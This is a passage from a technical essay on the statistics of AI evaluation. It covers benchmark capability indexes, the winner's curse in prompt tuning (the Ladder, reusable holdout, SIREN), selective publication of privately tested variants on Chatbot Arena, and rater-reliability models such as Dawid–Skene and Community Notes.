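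The choice of benchmarks matters as well as their number. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced the estimated reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, because CORE-Bench Hard separates the models particularly well. New benchmarks also have to share models and scaffolds with the old ones, for the same reason as in the toy example. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the comparison relies mainly on the nine models that appear on every benchmark.

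Hardy and colleagues checked two rankings of models, one by estimated model effects and one by plain average scores, against results on four other agent benchmarks. On average, the ranking by estimated effects agreed with the outside benchmarks on the order of about 89% of model pairs, compared with 73% for the ranking by plain averages. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and every bootstrap interval for the difference included zero. Some of the advantage probably comes from adjusting for which tests each model took rather than from shrinkage.

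### Different profiles behind one number

A common objection to overall scores is that they hide models' different strengths. A coding specialist and an all-rounder can get the same score, so it would be little help to a buyer who needs a coding model.

Ho and colleagues accept that capability has more than one dimension, and some models score better or worse on particular benchmarks than a single number predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first closely matched the index, and the second separated out models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics,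 a profile common among Claude models.

Still, the first dimension explains a lot of the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement may reflect progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

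The agent benchmarks agree much less. Across the 36 pairs of benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' data, the median Kendall correlation, which compares how two rankings order each pair of models, is only about 0.20, or about 0.3 on the scale Epoch uses. Noise in the smaller benchmarks and differences between scaffolds lower this figure, so it exaggerates how much the models' real strengths differ from one benchmark to another. The variance components give a better estimate because they separate out the noise. The model variance is 0.61 and the model × benchmark variance is 0.27, so about 70% of the lasting variation between models on one benchmark carries over to others, and the other 30% is specific to that benchmark. Both components have wide intervals.

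Separate scores for each domain are a partial answer, and Epoch now publishes some, but each domain needs enough data. The general index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate index for that field.

The size of a gap on the index is harder to interpret than the order of the models. *General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where a difference of 15 points need not mean the same thing at every level, because the modelling assumptions determine the spacing. Ho and colleagues' own tests support this. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both fitted equally well, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The data therefore can't determine which spacing is right.

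The spacing between capability estimates has some meaning outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their estimates with time horizons, which measure the time humans need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

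## Prompt tuning: reporting a score after searching on the same questions

In prompt tuning, the list of candidates grows during testing, whereas leaderboards and capability indexes start from a finished list of systems. A program called a tuner writes a prompt for a language model, scores it on a set of development questions, and uses the result to decide what to write next. At the end, the developer often reports the best prompt's score on those same questions. The winner's curse biases that score upward, but the size of the bias is hard to work out because the number of prompts tested no longer measures how wide the search was.

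### Counting the comparisons in an adaptive search

Suppose a tuner tests ten prompts, learns only whether each one beat the default prompt, and bases each new prompt on the results so far. There is one possible first prompt, two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts, and so on up to 512 possible tenth prompts, for a total of 1,023. The tuner runs only ten of them, but which ten depends partly on chance in which questions were chosen. For ten prompts fixed in advance, the expected overstatement is at most 1.54 standard errors. A safe limit for the adaptive case has to allow for all 1,023 prompts, which raises it to about 3.2 standard errors.

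Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give the general rule in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if k bits can record all the answers so far, the next candidate can be any of at most 2ᵏ. Exact scores take more bits to record than yes-or-no answers, so they allow many more candidates.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much a contestant can inflate a score when exact scores are reported. The contestant has to guess 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 52.6%. The contestant can score higher by taking a majority vote on each label among the lists that scored above 50%, because the vote adds up their small advantages over chance. By a normal approximation, the vote scores about 61%, although its accuracy on any other data is still 50%. With k submissions and n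 labels, the overstatement from this attack grows with √(k/n), whereas it grows only with √((log k)/n) when the contestant picks the best of k submissions fixed in advance.

### Two questions about the result

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions that a single reported score tends to mix up. One is which prompt looked best on these particular questions. The other is how well the whole procedure works: if someone ran the tuner again with the same budget and used whatever prompt it returned, what accuracy should they expect on new questions? They write the answer to the second question as

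θ(B) = E[accuracy on a new question of the prompt that the tuner returns with budget B]

The average is over the choice of development questions, the tuner's own randomness, and the new question. Someone choosing between two tuners needs θ(B), but a company that has already finished tuning needs the true accuracy of the one prompt it is about to use. The company can estimate that directly by testing the prompt on fresh questions, though one good prompt is little evidence of how often the tuner finds one.

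### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit predictions over and over and see a public score each time. The Ladder publishes less. It compares each submission with the best published score and does one of two things:

- If the new score is better by more than a margin η, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
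- Otherwise it repeats the old one.

With a margin of 5 percentage points, the published score can improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The contestant learns only when the score improved and by how much. Far fewer such histories are possible than sequences of exact scores, so there are far fewer candidates to allow for. In the worst case, the error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n.

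Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. In this version, a new submission has to beat the old one by one standard error of the difference between them. For two prompts that disagree on 30 of 200 questions, the standard error is √30/200, or 2.7 pp.

Under the voting attack, this version's published score rose only to about the score of the best random list. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the contest website Kaggle, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. But that competition had shown little overfitting, so the test shows only that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

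The guarantee is too weak for ordinary prompt tuning. With 100 prompts and 200 questions, the theorem allows an error of more than 50 percentage points even at the best choice of η. The Ladder also doesn't remove the ordinary winner's curse, since Blum and Hardt prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log k/n). A contestant with several accounts also gets several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several tuners working in parallel on the same questions would raise the same problem if they shared their results.

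### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues let the analyst do anything with a training set but put an algorithm, Thresholdout, between the analyst and the held-out data. For each query, such as the accuracy of a prompt, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score:

1. If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
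3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the first case, the analyst learns only that the training score was about right. In the second, the noise hides the exact held-out score. The noise provides differential privacy, which means replacing any single held-out example would hardly change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't detect single examples or fit a model to their quirks.

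Their simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with a coin-flip label and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the reused held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 percentage points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

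Here too, the proof requires far more data than the simulation. With a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, errors below 10 percentage points for 100 queries. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use.

### What happened on Kaggle

In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked how often these problems occur in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covered 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which supplies the scores contestants see, and a private part, which decides the winner. A model fitted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

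It found little sign of overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 percentage points and was negative about as often as positive. The five competitions with larger gaps had very small test sets or had not split the data at random. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were at most about 1 percentage point, even though one had 35,000 submissions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, calls the result deeply surprising.

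Blum and Hardt had suggested one explanation four years earlier. If people use a held-out set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best, they are following the Ladder without knowing it. A search overtunes when it ends with a setting that does worse on new data than one it chose earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automatic searches over the settings of learning algorithms and found no overtuning in about 60% of runs.

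The Kaggle result is little reassurance for prompt tuning, because the Kaggle test sets were much larger. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples, which keeps the standard error to at most 0.5 pp. The best score among 100 equally good models would then be overstated by only about 1.3 pp. With 200 questions, the same calculation gives up to 8.9 pp.

### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a reporting method for use after tuning. It needs a pool of questions that the tuner has not used.

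1. The tuner finishes, and its K best prompts form a frozen shortlist. Nobody adds to it afterwards.
2. A random split divides the question pool into two halves.
3. Each prompt k gets a score Sₖ on the first half. The scores determine weights by the softmax formula, qₖ = exp(Sₖ/λ)/Σ exp(Sⱼ/λ).
4. Each prompt gets a score Tₖ on the second half, and the result for this split is the weighted average Σ qₖTₖ.
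5. The method repeats steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

Within a split, no question influences both the weights and the scores they multiply, so luck in the first half can't inflate the result.

Zhang and colleagues compute the interval with a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap. They calculate how much each question moves the final estimate, both directly through the scores Tₖ and indirectly through the weights. They then multiply each question's centred contribution by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, add up the products, and repeat this 2,000 times. The spread of the sums gives the interval without rerunning the tuner or the language model. Using the same draw for a question across all systems and budgets preserves the sampling noise they share, so the method can also give intervals for comparisons between them.

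The weights have to be smooth because the calculation uses their derivatives. If the rule picks only the top prompt, a tiny change in the scores can change which prompt it picks. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, the coverage of 95% intervals fell to 89.8% under that rule but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with softmax weights.

#### Results on MMLU-Pro

The main experiment used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, two tuners (random search and DSPy, a widely used prompt optimiser), eleven small open models and four tuning budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with three simpler ways to report a score: the top prompt's score on the whole pool, the held-out score of the top prompt in one split, and the average of such scores over ten splits. The table gives each method's average difference from a common reference, in percentage points.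 The last row shows how often each method was right about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, judged by the same reference.

| | Top score | One split | Ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
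| Right about tuning, of 176 | 109 | 121 | 135 | 167 |

In one case where the conclusion changed, DSPy used 1.5 million tokens to tune the prompt for Yi-1.5 on mathematics. The default prompt scored 19.6% and the top tuned prompt scored 21.4%, an apparent gain of 1.8 percentage points, but SIREN gave 19.3%, a slight loss.

The table makes SIREN look better than it is. The reference is SIREN's own softmax rule, averaged over 100,000 splits of the same scores instead of ten, so SIREN's estimate was almost certain to be close to it. The rule also differs a lot from using only the best prompt. With λ = 1, the value in these experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5% and one that scores 30% gets 47.5%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and part of the top prompt's "bias" exists because that prompt really is better than average.

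Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second comparison, judging each method against its own rule's accuracy on fresh data. The top score then had an average error of 0.22 pp and SIREN 0.24 pp, and both were right about tuning in 165 of the 176 cases. So for Yi-1.5, the two reports may disagree mainly because one describes a chosen prompt and the other a mixture of prompts. Both errors are far below the noise in an ordinary test (1.4 pp for a score of 25% on 1,000 questions), so they are better evidence about how the methods compare than about their accuracy on new questions.

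In a simulation with 50 equally good prompts and 500 questions, any differences in score were due to luck. The top score was too high by 4.29 percentage points on average. Its usual 95% interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time, and whenever it missed, it was too high.

#### Limits

SIREN's guarantees apply only after the search, with the shortlist taken as given. They don't cover how much the shortlist would change if the tuner ran again, so the method doesn't fully estimate θ(B). A smaller λ would bring its rule closer to using the best prompt. At λ = 0.01, if one of two prompts leads by 1 percentage point, it gets 73% of the weight and the other gets 27%. But a smaller λ would also make the weights change abruptly when prompts have close scores, and would worsen the approximation behind the intervals.

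If a developer has a pool of unused questions and the tuner has already selected one prompt, scoring that prompt on the whole pool is simpler than using SIREN and gives an unbiased estimate and a valid interval. SIREN is useful when the same pool must also help choose among the finalists.

### A hundred similar prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures the overstatement for real prompts. Its data are tables showing which questions each prompt got right, for three text-classification tasks and two small language models. Drawing random subsets from these tables can simulate a search over N prompts on m questions any number of times without running the models again. The preprint varies N from 1 to 100 and m from 20 to 200.

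The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. It reached 8.8 percentage points for 100 prompts and 100 questions on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Resampling also reproduced the bias of an adaptive search with an evolutionary tuner, to within a 90% prediction band on all three tasks. This is evidence that a table of stored results can stand in for a live search, at least for this kind of tuner.

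Shared luck lowers the overstatement, and the preprint expresses this effect as an effective number of candidates. Its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model added the least variety, much less than hand-written prompts and paraphrases, contrary to the preprint's prediction.

Of the six reporting methods compared, a correction based on the effective number of prompts matched or beat all the others on mean squared error. A correction based on the full number of prompts subtracted so much that it did worse than no correction. The usual formula subtracts σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error of a score and N is the number of prompts. With 100 questions and accuracy near 50%, σ is 5 pp, so the formula subtracts 15 pp for the full 105 prompts and 7.9 pp for an effective number of 3.5.

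The second figure is close to the measured 8.8 pp, but this match depends on the formula, which gives only an upper limit and is too high for small N. Choosing the best of three or four truly independent prompts would overstate the score by at most about 5 pp. The effective number is therefore probably best treated as a setting that makes the formula match the measured overstatement, and a developer would have to estimate it again for each pool.

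The preprint also covers how to divide a fixed number of model runs between prompts and questions. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, almost all the runs should go to more questions. Where prompts could still improve accuracy, trying more of them remained worthwhile, even though they were so alike.

### The price of held-out questions and the price of a prior

Testing the winning prompt on held-out questions adds relatively few model runs. Testing 20 prompts on 200 questions takes 4,000 runs. Measuring the winner's accuracy to within 3 pp, at an accuracy of about 75%, takes 800 held-out questions and only 800 more runs, because only one prompt has to answer them. Finding 800 more questions with reliable answers is harder. In a specialised field where an expert has to write each one, a developer may not have them.

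Shrinkage needs no new questions, but it needs a prior over prompts, and an adaptive search makes that hard to estimate in three ways.

Ignoring shared luck makes the estimate of the true spread too small. Suppose the true spread is 3 pp, the standard error is 3.2 pp and the correlation between prompts' errors is 0.5. Only half of the noise variance shows up as differences between prompts, so the scores have a variance of about 9 + 5.25 = 14.25. Someone who subtracts the full noise variance of 10.5 estimates the true variance as 3.75 instead of 9, and uses a data weight of 0.26 instead of 0.63. For a prompt that scores 6 pp above the average, the estimated lead is then 1.6 pp instead of 3.8 pp. Estimating the correlation from the results on individual questions avoids this error, but it requires keeping the results of every prompt tested, including the failures.

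Later prompts also come from a different distribution than earlier ones. If the tuner works, they are better on average, so shrinking their scores towards the mean of the whole search goes too far. A regression of score on search round could give a better target. Using the score of the prompt that each new one was made from would count that prompt's luck twice, because both were scored on the same questions. This is a problem even though that score looks like a better predictor than the round.

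The third difficulty is worse because it violates shrinkage's assumption that a prompt's error averages zero before anyone looks at the scores. A tuner that reads the questions the current leader got wrong can write hints for ten of them into the next prompt. On a set of 200 questions, those hints can raise the score by as much as 5 pp, even if they are useless elsewhere. Retesting the prompt on the same questions reproduces the gain. Shrinkage with a data weight of 0.63 would leave more than 3 pp of a 5 pp gain in the estimate, and estimating the prior from the same scores cannot separate that gain from a real improvement.

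Testing on fresh questions exposes such hints, but only until the developer uses the results to guide more tuning. If they see a disappointing held-out score, run the tuner again and test the next winner on the same held-out questions, they have started another adaptive search.

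## Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of several privately tested models

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, receives new test questions all day, whereas they are scarce in prompt tuning. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site opened in 2023 as a university research project, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. By its second anniversary, LMArena had counted more than 3 million votes, over 400 public models and over 300 tests of unreleased models. In 2025 those private tests led to a dispute about how much a developer gains by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best.

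### From votes to scores

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Each language model i has a strength βᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the opponent's strength in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The fit chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a more familiar scale:

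score = 1000 + (400/ln 10) · β, or about 1000 + 173.7β

A 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

Suppose, ignoring ties, that model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. A's lead over B is 173.7 × ln(60/40), or 70 points, and B's lead over C is 173.7 × ln(75/25), or 191 points. A is therefore 261 points ahead of C and should win 82% of votes against it, even though voters have never compared the two directly.

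### The charge

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few developers test many private variants and choose which score to publish. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 pairs of answers from the site and asked each anonymous model who had made it. On the main leaderboard, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker. They also had no access to the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained.

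They instead estimated the possible gain by simulating a family of variants with an average true score of 1200 and recording the highest measured score as the number of variants grew. With 20 variants, the highest score was about 50 points above the score of a single submission. The paper's summary of these findings still gives a much larger figure, about 100 points for 10 variants.

They also ran two tests on the live site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

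If the published error bars are 95% intervals, the identical copies differ by 1.1 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. The two different versions differ by 2.2 standard errors, so they probably differ in quality. Subtracting the noise variance from the squared difference suggests a true spread of about 24 points among such versions, but one pair of scores is very weak evidence for a spread.

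### Arena's reply

Arena correctly objected that the simulated boost depends on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain requires the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points.

Arena's own estimate is a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The estimate comes from a simulation that used identical submissions and real Arena data, according to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena. In the note, Arena also objects that the researchers' simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

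### Fifty identical variants

Arena's estimate is easy to check. After n votes against equally strong opponents, the share of votes won has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At even odds, a small change in β changes the win probability by a quarter as much, so the standard error of β is four times as large, or 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 gives

σ = 347/√n points

With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is 6.3 points, treating the opponents' scores as known. Uneven contests are less informative, so against opponents 200 points weaker it would be 7.4 points.

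The expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high (2.25 × 6.3). Singh and colleagues get 17.7 in an appendix because they use the upper bound √(2 ln 50) instead of 2.25. Using the expected maximum for Meta's 27 variants gives about 13 points, if all of them were equally good and had 3,000 votes each.

Arena's figure of 11 points is therefore about right. A 14-point lead corresponds to winning only 52% of votes, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Selecting the best variant also makes the usual error bars misleading. The 95% interval around the best of 50 identical variants contains the true score only if all 50 errors are below 1.96 standard errors, which happens 28% of the time. Arena now shows a rank spread beside each score, which gives the best and worst rank that the models'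 confidence intervals allow, but the spread ignores selection if the intervals do.

### Variants that differ in quality

A developer would normally test variants that differ. If their true scores have a spread of τ, the data weight gives the share of the winner's lead that is real. For the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the averages in points are:

| True spread τ | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real gain | Luck |
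|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

As the variants become more different, the winner's lead grows but the part due to luck shrinks. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues describe the whole lead as bias and say that it remains even with unlimited votes. But the lead that remains is a real gain, because the developer would then be picking the variant that voters like most. With 3,000 votes per variant, about 47 of the 50 points in the 20-variant simulation would be real.

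"Real" here means that Arena's visitors truly prefer the chosen variant. They may prefer it for its style, and it may not be better at other tasks.

### How fast new votes dilute old ones

After release, a model keeps collecting votes, which serve as held-out data. If Arena counts old and new votes together, the score is roughly their average, weighted by number. With n₀ old votes and n₁ new ones, the overstatement falls to n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of its original size. For the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 old votes:

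| New votes | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstatement if old votes count, in points | 14.3 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Standard error of new votes alone, in points | – | 7.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Arena is right that the bias tends to zero as new votes come in, but halving it takes as many new votes as there were old ones. Dropping the old votes removes the bias immediately but makes the score noisier.

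The better choice depends on the true spread. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the winner's score after 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, again for the best of 50. The last column gives the error from shrinking the average of all 5,000 votes towards the mean of the 50 variants, assuming τ is known.

| True spread τ | All votes | New votes only | All votes, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
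| 0 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

If the variants' true spread is more than about 5 points, throwing away the old votes increases the error. Shrinkage has the smallest error in every row because it uses the old votes and corrects for the luck in them. Its advantage would be smaller if τ had to be estimated, especially in the first row.

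### From "provisional" to "preliminary"

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. This rule would have left much of the problem in place. The score of the best of 10 identical variants is still almost 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, and it would have had no label because the rule applies only to more than 10 models. The score of the best of 50 starts 14.3 points too high, and it would still have been 8.6 points too high when the label came off, if the votes from before release still counted.

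Arena adopted a broader but less definite rule. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before its release, however many variants the developer had tried. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the tag until the model has "enough fresh votes" but does not specify a number.

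The policy also allows Arena to list a model once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical variants would be rated about 25 points too high.

Its wording implies that pre-release votes count towards the first listed score, and it does not provide for removing them later. But Arena can remove them. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog gives no reason.

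Developers may still test several variants, and Arena sends them the results privately. They can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but Arena won't stop a test of a public model once it has begun. Selective publication therefore remains possible. The tag alerts readers to this possibility, but they can't tell from it how large the effect might be.

New votes also can't correct an earlier score if the released model differs from the one that Arena tested. Singh and colleagues complained that nothing guaranteed the two were the same. For models that Arena lists before their official release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

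### What a shrinkage estimate would add

Arena could replace the tag with a corrected score on the day of release. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. Their scores average 1380 with a standard deviation of 12, and the best is 1404. Subtracting the noise variance of 40 from the observed variance of 144 leaves 104 for τ², so the data weight is 104/144, or 0.72. The winner's estimated true score is then 1380 + 0.72 × 24, or about 1397, with a standard error of about 5 points. As new votes arrive, the data weight rises and the estimate relies less on the other variants.

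This calculation needs the scores of all 27 variants, including the 26 that the developer never released. Arena has these scores, but its readers see only the winner's, so they can't estimate τ, just as a company can't estimate its prior from launched changes alone. Shrinking the winner's score towards the average of the whole leaderboard would barely change it, as on SWE-bench Verified. If public scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the data weight is 0.996.

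Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests. With those scores, anyone could make the correction.

### Unequal access

Singh and colleagues also complain that developers did not have the same opportunities. They found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena replies that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that anyone may submit variants if there is capacity. It says large companies submit more because they build more models. It adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

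Access to votes and prompts was also uneven. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest share for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, which stops uneven sampling from distorting the scores. But developers still have the prompts they had already collected, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data.

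Those prompts may be useful for training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the live site is unknown. Any such gain would change the model's true score on the site, so it would persist when new votes were collected.

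The same is true of the real gain from testing many variants. With a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 variants is truly about 38 points better than the average one. Its developer could overtake a rival who submits only one variant, even if the rival's typical variant is 30 points stronger, unless the rival's internal tests are good at predicting what voters like. Singh and colleagues think this distorts the ranking, while Arena thinks it helps developers find their best model. Who is right depends on whether the leaderboard is supposed to compare the models that people can use or the developers who made them. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time, which would reduce the real gain in this example from 38 points to 16.

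## Raters who differ: medical records, Community Notes and panels of AI judges

The Bradley–Terry model behind Chatbot Arena has no term for the voter, so careless votes count as much as careful ones. When the same people rate many items, an analyst can estimate each person's reliability and weight their ratings accordingly. But these estimates are noisy too, and someone who has rated only a few items can look excellent by luck.

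### Estimating the truth and the raters together

Doctors who examine the same patient sometimes record different answers, and often nobody knows the right one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate the patients' true conditions and each doctor's error rates from the same records.

Their model gives each doctor r a table of probabilities π_r(k | j), the chance that the doctor records k when the truth is j. It assumes that the doctors' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition. The algorithm then alternates between patients and doctors:

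1. Start from the votes. If two of three doctors recorded condition j for a patient, give j a probability of 2/3.
2. Estimate each doctor's table, counting a patient with a 2/3 probability of j as two thirds of a case of j. π_r(k | j) is the share of doctor r's cases of j for which the doctor recorded k. Also estimate p_j, the share of all patients who have condition j.
3. Recalculate each patient's probabilities by Bayes' rule. The probability of j is proportional to p_j times the product of π_r(k_r | j) over the doctors who saw the patient, where k_r is what doctor r recorded.
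4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time and says yes, while two who are right 60% of the time say no. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, yes gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and no gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8, although a majority vote would give no. It would take six of the weaker doctors to outvote the better one, because each changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 9 for the better doctor.

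The tables also allow for doctors who err mostly in one direction. If a cautious doctor says yes for 95% of patients who have a disease and 40% of those who don't, a yes multiplies the odds of disease by only 2.4, while a no divides them by 12.

The algorithm can learn accuracies without knowing the truth because accurate raters agree with each other more often. Take the case of two possible answers, with each doctor equally accurate on both. Doctors with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A satisfies

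2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

In the example, the better doctor agrees with each of the others on 58% of patients, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. These rates give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 on the left-hand side. For the better doctor, (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so a is 90%.

But a = 10% also solves the equation, because doctors with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would agree exactly as often as doctors with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Starting from the majority vote leads the algorithm to the higher accuracies, which amounts to assuming that the majority is usually right. The method also needs many shared patients, because with 100, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6-point difference between 58% and 52%.

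### Raters with short records

Suppose a new doctor has seen three patients and matched the estimated truth each time. The maximum likelihood estimate of the doctor's error rate is then zero, so step 3 multiplies the probability of every other answer by zero, and the new doctor overrules any number of experienced colleagues. A doctor who is right 70% of the time has a 34% chance of starting this way. After three misses, the doctor's estimated accuracy would be zero, and the algorithm would treat each later yes from that doctor as proof of no.

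A beta prior on the accuracy prevents both mistakes. With a Beta(7, 3) prior, which adds ten imaginary ratings to every record, seven of them right, the estimates are:

| Record | Raw accuracy | Shrunken accuracy | Factor by which a vote changes the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 right | 0% | 54% | 1.2 |
| 3 of 3 right | 100% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 270 of 300 right | 90% | 89% | 8.4 |

The new doctor with a perfect start now gets less weight than the experienced one. With many raters, an analyst can estimate the prior from their records, which is empirical Bayes applied to raters instead of candidates. A doctor's full error table needs a separate prior for each true condition, and the prior matters most for rare conditions because they provide the fewest cases.

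### Community Notes

Dawid and Skene's model works badly when raters disagree for political reasons. A partisan who always approves of one side's claims is very predictable, and a model that gives more weight to raters who agree with each other can wrongly count that predictability as reliability, especially if most raters belong to the same side.

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, faces this problem every day. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its estimated helpfulness passes a threshold. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method when the site was still Twitter and the programme was called Birdwatch. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

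r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

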